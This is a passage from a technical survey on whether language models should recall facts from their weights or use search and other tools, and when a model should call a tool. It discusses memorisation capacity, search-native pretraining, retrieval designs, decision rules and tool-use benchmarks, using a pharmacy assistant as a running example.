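A similar result holds for arithmetic. *T1* (2025) considers a model that checks whether $a + b = c$. If the model learns the sums as a table, the information it must store grows with the cube of the range of numbers. With a tool that checks sums, it doesn't need to store any of them. A model that had learned how to add would not need the table either, so the case for tools is strongest for facts that follow no rule, such as which drugs are scarce.

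### What models learned in practice

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Houliston and colleagues therefore trained very small models, with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters, on invented people who each had a birthplace, birth date, address and occupation. Some models had to answer directly, while others had to write a database query and then put the reply into a sentence. For each number of facts, they looked for the smallest model that recalled at least 95% of them.

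Without the tool, the minimum model size rose by roughly eight parameters for each additional fact. A fact in this data carries 7.8 bits on average, so the models stored about 1 bit per parameter, half of Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate. With the tool, the minimum size also rose at first but levelled off at around 1,000 facts.

To find out what had changed at that point, the researchers connected the models to databases of people who had not appeared in training. Models trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts had memorised their training examples despite having a tool, and they did worse than a program that gives the same answer to every question. Models trained on more facts had learned to write a query for any name, and they stayed accurate on the new databases. Memorising is apparently easier when there are few facts, so access to a tool doesn't by itself teach a model to look things up. Someone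 training a model to use a new database would want far more varied examples than a short list of common drugs.

Models that have already had general training learn much faster. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM2 models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion, using between 500 and 50,000 of the invented facts. Once there were enough facts to prompt tool use at all, the models learned to query the database in fewer than 20 training steps, regardless of how many facts it held. Memorising took longer as the number of facts grew.

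The researchers then checked for damage with HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible of four ways to continue a text. Memorising the facts lowered scores, most of all for small models with many facts, while learning to use the tool left scores almost unchanged. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their scores also fell when they memorised more than about 10,000 facts. Memorising also changed the models' predictions on unrelated prompts much more than tool training did. Tool training was sometimes unstable, though, and the researchers found it best to stop soon after a model had learned the format.

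They attribute the damage partly to limited capacity, but that can hardly be the reason in the larger models. The 50,000 facts come to about 390,000 bits, and by the estimate of 2 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold 16 billion bits. More likely, training on thousands of unrelated statements disturbed weights that the models' general abilities depend on. They do not report using replay, so their result is a good reason not to fine-tune a model on a bare list of facts but weaker evidence against continued pretraining with replay.

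### Facts that do not come in rows

The database in the proof always returns the right value to a correctly written query, and the name in the question always matches the name in the database. But a pharmacist might write "wolfberry", another name for goji. If the model copies that into its query, a database that lists only "goji" returns an error. The case of the patient who drinks a glass of juice every day is harder still, because the question about blood tests contains no name for the model to copy. Houliston and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may not reflect the complexity of real knowledge.

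The lower bound also assumes that any combination of facts is possible. In another experiment, the researchers made members of the same invented family increasingly likely to share a birthplace, address and occupation. The more the facts overlapped, the fewer parameters a model needed to recall them, because it could store a pattern once instead of separate facts for each person. Pharmacology has many such patterns. Drugs of the same class tend to share a mechanism and side effects, so a model can store much of what it needs about them in few parameters. The shortage list follows almost no pattern, so it takes more parameters per fact to memorise and is a natural candidate for a database.

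### Teaching search during pretraining

Developers usually teach a model to use tools after pretraining, when it has already done most of its training by predicting text without help. *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) puts searches into the pretraining text. Its method, Search-Native Pretraining, turns ordinary documents into examples of looking things up.

1. **Mark where a search would help.** A large model, GLM-5.2, reads 10,000 Wikipedia articles and marks places where a search could help predict a coming name, date or quantity. It then writes a query for each place from the preceding text alone, which reduces the risk that the query gives away the answer.
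2. **Extend this to the whole corpus.** A smaller model, Gemma 4 E4B, learns from these examples and inserts queries into all the other documents.
3. **Add search results.** A keyword search engine runs each query on an index of 134 million web documents. Software keeps the sentences that best match the query, and drops the whole insertion if they have too little in common with what the document goes on to say.
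4. **Train a new model from scratch** on the expanded documents.

In one of the researchers' examples, a search can go between "Dante Alighieri was born in" and "May 1265". The new model trains on the query and on the date, but not on the search result between them. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \notin R}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $R$ is the set of positions that hold search results. The model can read the results, since they are among the earlier tokens, but it gains nothing by learning to reproduce them. When a result gives the year of Dante's birth, the model can predict "1265" by reading it, so training puts less pressure on the weights to store it.

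The researchers trained one model with 360 million parameters on Wikipedia and others with 400 million, 1.4 billion and 3.3 billion on educational web pages. They compared each with an ordinary model of the same size, trained with about the same amount of computation, on eight sets of questions. Four sets asked about single facts and four required combining facts. Before fine-tuning, the ordinary models received the search results that the search-trained models had found. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds on conversations with many searches, and after that each model wrote its own queries. The table gives average accuracy for the models trained on web pages. The scoring method changed after fine-tuning, so scores are comparable only within each stage.

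| Parameters | Ordinary, before fine-tuning | Search-trained, before fine-tuning | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Search-trained, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 7.5% | 24.8% | 22.4% | 26.2% |
| 1.4 billion | 18.6% | 30.3% | 33.1% | 36.0% |
| 3.3 billion | 23.9% | 32.0% | 36.9% | 39.4% |

Before fine-tuning, the search-trained model with 1.4 billion parameters clearly beat the ordinary model with 3.3 billion. Afterwards it was 0.9 points behind, which is within the margin of error. The ordinary model had used as much computation as a search-trained model of its own size, and therefore about five times as much as the smaller model. The gap was wider on Bamboogle, a small set of difficult two-step questions, where the larger model scored 24.0% and the smaller one 13.2%, though both figures have wide margins of error.

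Fine-tuning closed much of the gap between the ordinary models and the search-trained ones, and the remaining gap shrank as the models grew. When Ponkshe and colleagues gave all the fine-tuned models queries written by a stronger model, the search-trained models still did better at the two smaller sizes, but the ordinary model did better at 3.3 billion parameters. At that size, search training seems to help models write better queries but no longer helps them use the results better. Today's commercial models are much larger, and nobody has shown that they would gain from this kind of pretraining.

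The search-trained models also answered fewer questions correctly without search. On FreshQA, a question set that includes many about current facts, the ordinary 3.3-billion-parameter model answered 13.2% correctly from its weights before fine-tuning, and the search-trained one 8.8%. The method is partly intended to have this effect, but some of the loss may come from training on less text. The search-trained model spent much of its computation on queries and results, so it trained on 64 billion tokens of document text, compared with 99.8 billion for the ordinary model. Such a model would be less useful to a hospital whose network had failed.

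Search training made the models more likely to follow the evidence they retrieved, even when it was false, so it reduces mistakes only if the sources are right. The researchers took facts from the training documents and rewrote the supporting evidence to back a wrong value, such as 1889 instead of 1879 for the year of Einstein's birth. They measured each model's preference as the log-probability of the true value minus that of the false one. For the fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter models, false evidence lowered this figure from 0.21 to −1.47 with search training and from 0.25 to −0.82 without it. Before fine-tuning, models of this size were about equally easy to mislead with or without search training.

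The results also do not show that these models can identify when a search is needed. In the question-answering tests, the researchers inserted the marker that opens a search at the start of every answer. The model could not search again on single-fact questions, but could choose to search once more on the others. The scores therefore measure how well a model searches and reads once it has been made to search. The models may have learned something about when to search, since the training documents contain examples of where a search helps, but a forced search cannot show whether they did.

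In a smaller experiment relevant to the perfect database in Houliston and colleagues' proof, Ponkshe and colleagues trained a version of the 360-million-parameter model on search results that always contained the answer. It relied on search results more than the standard version did, but with a real search engine it answered only 9.7% of the single-fact questions, compared with 12.2% for the standard version. Training with imperfect results seems to prepare a model better for real search results.

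### Leaving the facts out of the training loss

Search-Native Pretraining still scores the model on "May 1265". A limited memory language model (LMLM), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes further and is designed to move facts out of the weights. During pretraining, facts go into a database of triples, much like those in Houliston and colleagues' proof, and the model learns to write a lookup such as "Dante Alighieri, birth date" wherever it needs one. Feldman and colleagues say that triples make the database easy to read and edit but exclude facts that don't fit that form, and that a lookup can fail because of its exact wording.

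Their own version, Co-LMLM, stores short pieces of text instead of triples. Software first marks the facts in each training document and writes a question that each fact answers. The training loss skips the marked words, so the model isn't trained to predict them and learns only to produce a marker where a fact belongs. When the model produces this marker in use, its internal state, a long list of numbers, serves as the query. The system inserts the text of the stored entry whose list of numbers is most similar, and the model continues writing.

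For this to work, the internal state has to represent what the model is looking for. Feldman and colleagues add a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 0.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$$

The matching term is small when the state after "Dante Alighieri was born in" is close to the state after the question "When was Dante Alighieri born?" and far from the states after other questions. The model learns from this to search by meaning, without writing a query in words. Adding a new corpus requires no further training. The software marks the facts, the model reads the text once, and the entries go into the store, each with a link to its source document.

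A Co-LMLM with 360 million parameters predicted articles from Simple English Wikipedia better than a standard model of the same size trained on 40 times as much data. The researchers chose these articles because the store was likely to cover their facts, so the test does not show what happens when an entry is missing. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, the model scored about as well as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model this small could not recall so many facts by itself, so the score mainly reflects the store's size and quality.

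Ponkshe and colleagues compared both designs with their own, using the same sources for each pair. On the eight question sets, their 400-million-parameter model averaged 19.8% and Co-LMLM 19.1%. The older LMLM averaged 6.9%, against 5.7% for their Wikipedia model, but its rigid store worked well only for questions that matched the form of its entries. Its lead came from PopQA, whose questions derive from triples like those in its database, and where it scored 25.6% against 5.1%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which requires connecting facts from several articles, it scored 0.6% against 15.4%.

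All these models are small, and a developer has to pretrain them from scratch, so a hospital cannot convert the model it already uses into one of them.

### Searching a private corpus from the command line

An existing model can search a hospital's files directly if it is good at using a computer. With the usual retrieval system, an agent never sees a passage outside the few best matches for its query. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, study an alternative they call direct corpus interaction. The agent works at a command line with ordinary programs such as `grep`, which prints every line containing a given string, and `find`, which lists files by name. This method needs no index, so a new case report is searchable as soon as someone saves it.

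For the goji question, such a search might go like this.

1. The agent runs `grep` for "goji" and gets a list of matching lines in several hundred files.
2. It narrows the list to files that also contain "warfarin", which leaves two.
3. It opens the first file around the match and reads that the patient had been drinking a tea made from *Lycium barbarum*.
4. It searches all the files again for the Latin name and finds a third report that never uses the word "goji".

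The cleanest test used BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions over a fixed collection of documents. Li and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 either a standard retrieval tool or the command line. With the command line, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 80.0% and the cost of running the whole test fell from $1,440 to $1,016. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, an agent built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, averaged 83.0%, 30.7 points above the best earlier retrieval agent. That comparison is between whole systems, so a stronger model may account for part of the gap. But the method does not depend on an expensive model, since a minimal agent built on GPT-5.4 nano, with only a command line and a way to read files, also beat the retrieval baselines on most of the tests.

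Li and colleagues found that the command-line agent did better mainly because of how it used documents, rather than because it found more of the relevant ones. On BrowseComp-Plus, it often beat the retrieval agent even on questions where the retrieval agent had found some or all of the right documents. For example, it would search within a document for an exact term, check the lines around it, and use a detail found there for the next search. This is useful for material like the long filings in FinanceBench, on which models relying on trained-in knowledge did badly.

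This method can fill the model's context, because a search for a common word can return thousands of lines. In the stricter settings that Li and colleagues tested, the agent's software cut each result to 20,000 characters and cleared older results once the total passed 240,000. They also consider conventional indexes effective for large collections that rarely change. Their tests used public benchmarks, whose documents are probably tidier than a hospital's scanned letters and abbreviated notes.

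Exact matching also makes the agent depend on the knowledge in its weights. A retrieval system that compares meanings may connect "wolfberry" with "goji", but `grep` will not, so the agent has to supply the other name itself. It also needs enough pharmacology to search for "INR", a measure of how slowly blood clots, because a page that reports a raised INR could be about warfarin without naming the drug.

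## The case for choosing question by question

The third position is that a developer should provide both sources and let the model pick one for each question. In principle, this can do at least as well as always searching or never searching, because the model can still do either. In practice, a model can choose badly and score lower than it would with a fixed rule. The case for choosing therefore depends on how often the better source changes from one question to the next, and on how well a model can tell which source is better.

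### Looking up only the obscure

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) made an early version of the argument in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They turned entries from the Wikidata database into PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works, such as who directed a given film. They measured how well known each subject was by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Ten models from the GPT-Neo, OPT and GPT-3 families answered the questions first from memory and then with a paragraph that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia.

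Without retrieval, larger models were more accurate on popular subjects but hardly more accurate on obscure ones. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters scored 15% and the best version of GPT-3 only 19%. Retrieval helped a great deal on these questions, but on popular subjects GPT-3 did as well or better without it.

Over the whole set, the retrieved paragraph turned 17% of GPT-3's answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. Another 24% were right with or without it. Failed searches seem to have caused most of the harm. When retrieval turned a right answer wrong, the paragraph contained the right answer only 14% of the time, compared with 42% overall.

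GPT-3 was therefore right on 34% of the questions from memory and 41% with retrieval, but at least one of the two answers was right on 51%. Compared with always retrieving, a system that chooses question by question gains whenever it skips a harmful search and loses whenever it skips a helpful one. Since there were 17 helpful searches for every 10 harmful ones, it has to skip harmful searches at more than 1.7 times the rate of helpful ones to improve accuracy, and skipping at random lowers it.

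Mallen and colleagues had models retrieve only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each of 16 kinds of question, using a sample of questions with known answers. The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than any method that treated all questions alike. That version had GPT-3 write its own background passage before answering questions about popular subjects. Small models gained little, because they knew so few of the answers that retrieving was nearly always better.

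Popularity is only a rough guide. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) found that models can retain common kinds of facts even about less common subjects, so the researchers based the choice on both the subject and the relation the question asks about. For the pharmacy, a threshold on page views would make the model answer every question about warfarin from memory, including the one about goji juice. The model would also answer from memory whether amoxicillin is scarce this month, because amoxicillin is a very well-known drug.

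### When a call is worth making

Popularity matters only because it helps predict whether the model will be right. A better rule would use that chance directly, along with the chance of being right with the tool. Let $p$ be the model's chance of answering correctly unaided, $q$ its chance with the tool, and $c$ the cost of a call. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one $-\lambda$, and abstaining, which means declining to answer, scores 0. The expected scores are then

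$$\text{answer unaided: } p - \lambda(1-p) = p(1+\lambda) - \lambda$$

$$\text{call the tool: } q(1+\lambda) - \lambda - c$$

The model should call when the second score is higher than both the first and 0. Rearranging gives two conditions:

$$q - p > \frac{c}{1+\lambda} \qquad\text{and}\qquad q > \frac{\lambda + c}{1+\lambda}$$

The first condition requires the tool to improve the model's chance of answering correctly by enough to justify the call. The second requires the answer after the call to be reliable enough to be better than no answer.

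For example, if $q = 0.85$, $\lambda = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, a call is worth $0.85 \times 2 - 1 - 0.1 = 0.6$. An unaided answer is worth $2p - 1$, which equals 0.6 at $p = 0.80$. The model should therefore call the tool if its chance of being right without it is below 80%, and answer from memory if that chance is above 80%.

The pharmacist's three questions come out differently. The chances in this table are also invented, with $\lambda$ and $c$ as before.

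| Question | $p$ | $q$ | Score from memory | Score with a call | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How warfarin works | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 | Answer from memory |
| This month's shortage list | 0.20 | 0.97 | −0.60 | 0.84 | Call |
| Warfarin and goji berries | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.10 | Abstain |

A search would improve the model's chances of answering the goji question correctly, but the model would still be wrong half the time, so it should tell the pharmacist that it does not know.

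The penalty for errors also affects whether a model should use a tool, answer from memory or abstain. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer about a dose is nine times the reward for a right one, so $\lambda = 9$. A tool then needs to raise the chance of being right by only one percentage point to beat answering from memory. However, the final answer must be right more than 91% of the time to beat abstaining, so a tool with $q = 0.85$ is no longer good enough. Tests that penalise wrong answers set $\lambda$ above 0, while tests that only count right answers set it to 0 and give the model no reason to abstain.

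For simplicity, the rule assumes that the model answers after one call. A real assistant can read a poor search result and then abstain, which makes calling more attractive. The rule also combines the price of a call and the delay into a single term, $c$.

Even so, a model can sometimes rule out a call from $p$ alone. Since $q$ cannot exceed 1, a call gains at most $(1-p)(1+\lambda)$. With the first set of numbers, even a perfect tool is not worth calling once $p$ passes 0.95. Below that point the choice also depends on $q$, which the model cannot estimate without knowing something about the tool.

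### Four policies compared

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of these choices. It examines need and utility, as defined earlier, and affordability, which is whether the gain from a call justifies its cost. When a budget covers only some of the questions, affordability means giving the calls to the questions that gain most from them.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, and six open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Each model had either web search or a calculator, with three tasks for each tool.

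- **Web search:** describing 500 entities that had come up in real ChatGPT conversations, answering 500 questions from real users, and answering 314 short factual questions from a benchmark called BFCL.
- **Calculator:** school word problems with large numbers in place of small ones (GSM-Hard), products of several numbers, and squares of numbers with up to 40 digits.

Each model did every task without the tool, with a required tool call, and while free to choose whether to call it. The researchers used the first two sets of results to work out a fourth policy, which keeps the better of the two answers to each question. On the entity task, another model split each description into separate claims and checked them on the web, and the score is the share of claims that were correct. The figures in brackets show how often the model searched.

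| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
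| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

The last column is the best evidence for choosing question by question. Its scores are 5 to 13 points higher than those from always searching, with about half as many searches. When the models made the choice themselves, none beat always searching. GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the entities but scored the same as it would have without searching. Three of the open models hardly chose, since they searched almost every time, and Mistral never searched.

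Other policies worked better on other tasks, which also supports the third position. On the BFCL questions, compulsory search lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.65 to 0.57. The model scored 0.66 when it chose for itself, and the hindsight policy reached 0.76 while searching on only 11% of the questions. On the real users' questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored higher when it decided for itself (0.57) than when it never searched (0.53) or always searched (0.45).

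The calculator tasks range from ones a model can do unaided to ones it can rarely do without the calculator. GPT-5.5 got 99% of the ordinary products right unaided, yet it used the calculator for 66% of them. On the squares of very long numbers, most of the open models got almost nothing right without the calculator and almost everything right with it, so they had no reason to choose question by question. Llama 3.2 3B's score on the word problems fell from 0.18 without the calculator to 0.02 with it. The calculator does not make mistakes, so the drop came from how the model used it.

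The search tool was fairly weak. It returned up to five results, each with a title, a short excerpt and a link, and the models had to answer in at most 512 tokens. An agent that can open the pages and search again would probably gain more from searching than these models did. Changing the search engine made little difference, though. With three alternatives, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the entity task when it always searched, and 0.81 to 0.82 when the choice of whether to search was made in hindsight.

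### Searches that do harm

Wu and colleagues sorted GPT-OSS-120B's 500 entity descriptions into three bands by score: up to 0.1, above 0.1 and up to 0.9, and above 0.9. Without search, 350 descriptions fell in the two lower bands, and they counted these as cases where the model needed help. Search moved 44% of these to a higher band and left 54% in the same band. Of the 150 descriptions already in the top band, 32% dropped to a lower band with search.

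The description of "Sky Blue" was one of those that got worse. Without search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour, and every claim was correct. With search, it received pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and about a women's team in New Jersey. It wrote about the two teams, and only 58% of its claims were correct.

The example also shows a limit of the score, which measures whether claims are correct but not whether they answer the right question. A user who types "Sky Blue" might well mean the football club, and an accurate description of the colour would then get full marks but be useless to them. Wu and colleagues rated GPT-OSS-120B's descriptions separately for relevance and completeness, and search also slightly lowered some of those ratings that had been perfect without it.

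### Why no real policy can reach the hindsight score

The hindsight policy compares two finished answers and takes the one that scored higher. A real assistant must choose before seeing either, so Wu and colleagues treat the hindsight score as an upper bound. The bound is loose because luck accounts for part of the score.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly from memory and an 85% chance with search, and that whether one answer is right is independent of whether the other is. If only accuracy counts, the best possible policy is to search every time, which scores 85%. The hindsight policy fails only when both answers are wrong, so it scores $1 - 0.20 \times 0.15 = 97\%$. The 12-point difference is entirely due to chance, since in this example nothing about a question shows which answer will be right.

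Some of the measured gap must be of this kind. GPT-5.5 ran at a setting that makes its answers vary from run to run, and the judge's errors add to the variation. The 8-point gap between its score with constant search and its hindsight score therefore overstates what better decisions could gain, though nobody has measured by how much. Repeating each question several times under both conditions would give estimates of $p$ and $q$, and a policy based on those estimates would be a fairer target.

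### What models report and what they do

To follow the decision rule, a model first needs an estimate of $p$. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model. Wu and colleagues asked each model whether it knew the answer or needed help, without mentioning a search tool, and compared the replies with what the model later did.

The models' replies about whether they needed help depended noticeably on the wording of the request, and how well the replies matched behaviour varied by model. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had reported needing help. Llama 3.2 3B searched for every entity, whatever it had reported. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting that it needed no help, and its reports included both claims of needing help when it didn't and claims of not needing help when it did.

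The models managed budgets poorly as well. The prompt gave a total budget of $10,000, the price of a search, and the number of searches already made. When it also gave the number of searches left, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still overspent. When they had to work out that number themselves, none kept its searching under control. They were also poor at saving searches for the questions that would benefit most, though this is hard when each question must be handled before the later ones are available.

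Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured need more carefully in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They had four small models answer each question ten times without a tool, and counted a model as needing help if it was wrong even once. The models' decisions about whether to use a tool conflicted with this measure on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and on 30.8% to 41.8% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. The measure is strict, because a model that is right nine times out of ten counts as needing a tool, even though it should answer from memory under the illustrative numbers above.

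The same model can overuse one tool and underuse another. Qwen3-8B used the calculator needlessly on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems and failed to use it when needed on only 3.5%. On TruthfulQA, it missed needed searches (17.9%) more often than it made needless ones (13.2%). Telling this model to call tools less often would help it with arithmetic but hurt it on factual questions.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions of that kind. By default, the models used tools too much. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. When a prompt described the tools as expensive and asked the models to use them sparingly, the models also cut calls on tasks they could not do without tools. For Qwen3-4B, giving up one call per task lowered accuracy by 17 points on easy tasks and by 42 on hard ones.

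### Reading need from the model's internal state

Another approach uses the model's internal state rather than what it writes. After the model has read a question, a small classifier can learn to predict from that state whether the model will need help. Wu and colleagues trained such a classifier for each of the six open models. Unlike methods that train a model to decide differently, this leaves the models unchanged.

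For most models, the classifier predicted need more accurately than the model's own report, and the improvement was largest for the smaller models. It also led to better scores on the entity task than a classifier that reads only the question, which suggests that the internal state holds information about what this particular model can do.

A common measure for such classifiers is AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen question that needs help higher than one that does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In predicting need, Wu and colleagues' classifiers reached 0.55 to 0.80 on the entity task, 0.54 to 0.67 on real users' questions and 0.50 to 0.88 on BFCL. Sun and colleagues report 0.89 to 0.96 using a similar method on their own benchmark.

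The difference probably comes from the questions. Sun and colleagues' hard tasks include arithmetic with enormous numbers and questions about invented people and events, which a classifier can learn to recognise. Real questions give fewer clues. Cheng and colleagues found it easier to detect when a tool was needed in arithmetic, where hard problems look hard, than in factual questions. "Does goji interact with warfarin?" is as short and plain as "Does aspirin interact with warfarin?", but far less has been written about goji. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports results between these extremes for agents working through tasks step by step. Its classifiers correctly identified whether a step needed a tool 75% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71% for Gemma.

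Both Sun and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues conclude that models know when they need a tool but fail to act on it. This conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. A classifier that can detect this need from a model's internal state shows that the state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Cheng and colleagues' measurements suggest that the model mostly doesn't use it. In the last layers, just before the model writes its first token, the pattern that marks need is almost unrelated to the pattern that precedes a tool call.

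In either case, outside software can use the signal. When Cheng and colleagues forced or blocked tool calls according to their classifier, Qwen3-8B's mismatches between calling a tool and needing one fell from 41.6% to 9.4% in arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on TruthfulQA. These figures don't show whether the answers improved. Sun and colleagues, who did measure accuracy, began the model's reply with a sentence stating either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool, depending on the classifier. This removed 38% of tool calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7%.

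Wu and colleagues used their classifier to allocate a limited number of searches. When there were enough searches for 40% of the entities, giving them to the questions with the highest predicted need produced scores of 0.78 for Qwen3-30B-IT and 0.71 for Gemma, compared with 0.74 and 0.67 when the models decided for themselves when to search. The classifier had the advantage of ranking all the questions at once, whereas a live assistant would have to set a threshold in advance.

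### Why utility is harder to predict

Better predictions of when a model needs help can lead to worse answers. On the real users' questions, where compulsory search had lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score, following the need classifier made the model search on 68% of questions instead of 38%, and its score fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The classifier may have been right that the model needed help with many of these questions, but the search results did not provide it.

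Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier to predict utility, meaning whether a call would improve the answer. Its AUROC was lower than the need classifier's in 13 of the 18 combinations of open model and search task. Giving the utility classifier a description of the tool did not consistently help, and the policies based on it stayed well below the hindsight score.

The decision rule explains why. Need depends on $p$, which is a fact about the model and the question. Utility also depends on $q$, which depends on what the search engine will return and how the model will use it. A pharmacy assistant's internal state may reflect that it has learned little about goji, but it cannot reflect whether the hospital's interaction database covers herbal products unless the assistant has used the database before or the database's description lists its contents. Wu and colleagues' search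 tool had the kind of one-line description that developers often write, which did not mention where the tool fails.

A developer can use logs of past questions to measure how often each tool improved the answer for each kind of question, which the model cannot predict. Mallen and colleagues similarly used a sample to set a threshold for each kind.

### Overuse and underuse in one benchmark

Most tests of tool decisions focus on needless calls. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures both overuse and underuse of tools. Of its 1,076 tasks, 310 require tools throughout, 398 require none, and 368 require them only in part, as when a user asks for the capital of France and today's weather there.

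Under the rubric used to classify tools, a tool counts as necessary if it changes something in the outside world, uses live or private data, handles more data than fits in the model's context, performs exact computation, or works with media that language models cannot process. Translation and summarising tools count as unnecessary.

Each of 18 models then took two tests. In the "knowing" test, the model saw the task and the available tools and marked which ones it would need, without doing the task. In the "acting" test, it did the task and used whatever tools it liked. If $X$ is the set of tools that a model chose and $T$ the set that the task requires, the score is

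$$J = \frac{|X \cap T|}{|X \cup T|}, \qquad 1 - J = \underbrace{\frac{|X \setminus T|}{|X \cup T|}}_{\text{overuse}} + \underbrace{\frac{|T \setminus X|}{|X \cup T|}}_{\text{underuse}}$$

Suppose the shortage question requires only the shortage database, but the assistant also queries the interaction database. Only one of the two tools it chose was required, so $J$ is 0.5 and the other 0.5 is overuse. If a task requires no tools, $J$ is 1 when the model calls none and 0 otherwise, so overuse across those tasks is the share on which the model called a tool.

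| Model | Underuse when tools were required | Marked a tool as needed when none was | Called a tool when none was needed | Completed the tasks that needed no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.6% | 5.8% | 41.5% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 31.9% | 67.3% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.8% | 63.3% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 3.7% | 55.3% | 85.6% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.5% | 66.6% | 82.7% | 83.4% |

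On tasks that required tools, all the models were nearly perfect at marking the right tools, scoring 97% to 99%, but they did not always call them. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gap, with underuse of 44.1%. Errors were far more common on tasks that required no tools. GPT-5 marked tools as needed on only 5.8% of these tasks but called one on 41.5%. Gemini 3 Pro's two figures were close, so its main problem was judging need.

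The models made both errors on the mixed tasks. GPT-5.5's underuse was 15.7% and its overuse 34.3%, while GPT-5's were 36.5% and 26.8%. When ten irrelevant tools were added to the list, the models both judged and acted correctly less often on every kind of task, so a hospital has reason not to connect every database it owns.

Li, Yue and colleagues report that models with better judgement about tools also complete more tasks, but the last column of the table doesn't fit that claim well. GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were the most likely to refrain from calling a tool on tasks that needed none, yet they completed only 59% to 61% of those tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called tools on most of them and completed 96%.

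The models differ in many other ways, so this does not prove that the extra calls helped. But the rubric gives a task the same label for every model, even though a tool that one model doesn't need may improve another's answer. Some of the calls counted as overuse here could therefore have positive utility. Testing this would require running the same model on each task with and without the tools, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

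## What each route can cover, and whether one can replace the other

Choosing a source for each question is worthwhile only if each source can answer questions that the other cannot. The search tool would add nothing if the model could recall everything in the hospital's documents, and there would be little reason to train on those documents if a search always found the right passage. In practice both sources have gaps, and the less those gaps overlap, the more useful it is to have both.

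### Facts that few documents mention

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's recall of a fact depends on the number of training documents that support it. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 documents supported the answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. The counts are rough, since only a third of a sample of 300 documents contained enough information to answer the question they were matched to.

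People who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the questions with the fewest supporting documents, so questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder. To test whether the number of documents affects a model's accuracy, the researchers picked trivia questions with many, some or few supporting documents, deleted all of those documents from a training corpus, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had lost many documents but hardly changed on those that had lost few, most of which the original model had already got wrong.

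Adding another general corpus would probably not help much, because Kandpal and colleagues found that facts that were rare in one of the five corpora they examined tended to be rare in the others. They also extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need more than a billion billion parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 supporting documents.

That estimate came from models of 2022. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 models, some of them recent, by asking each for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the references are real, accurate and on topic. For 16 models of known size, the best fit was

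$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of published works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Dividing 0.46 by 1.48 shows how the two trade off: ten times as many works on a topic help about as much as doubling the model's size. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores.

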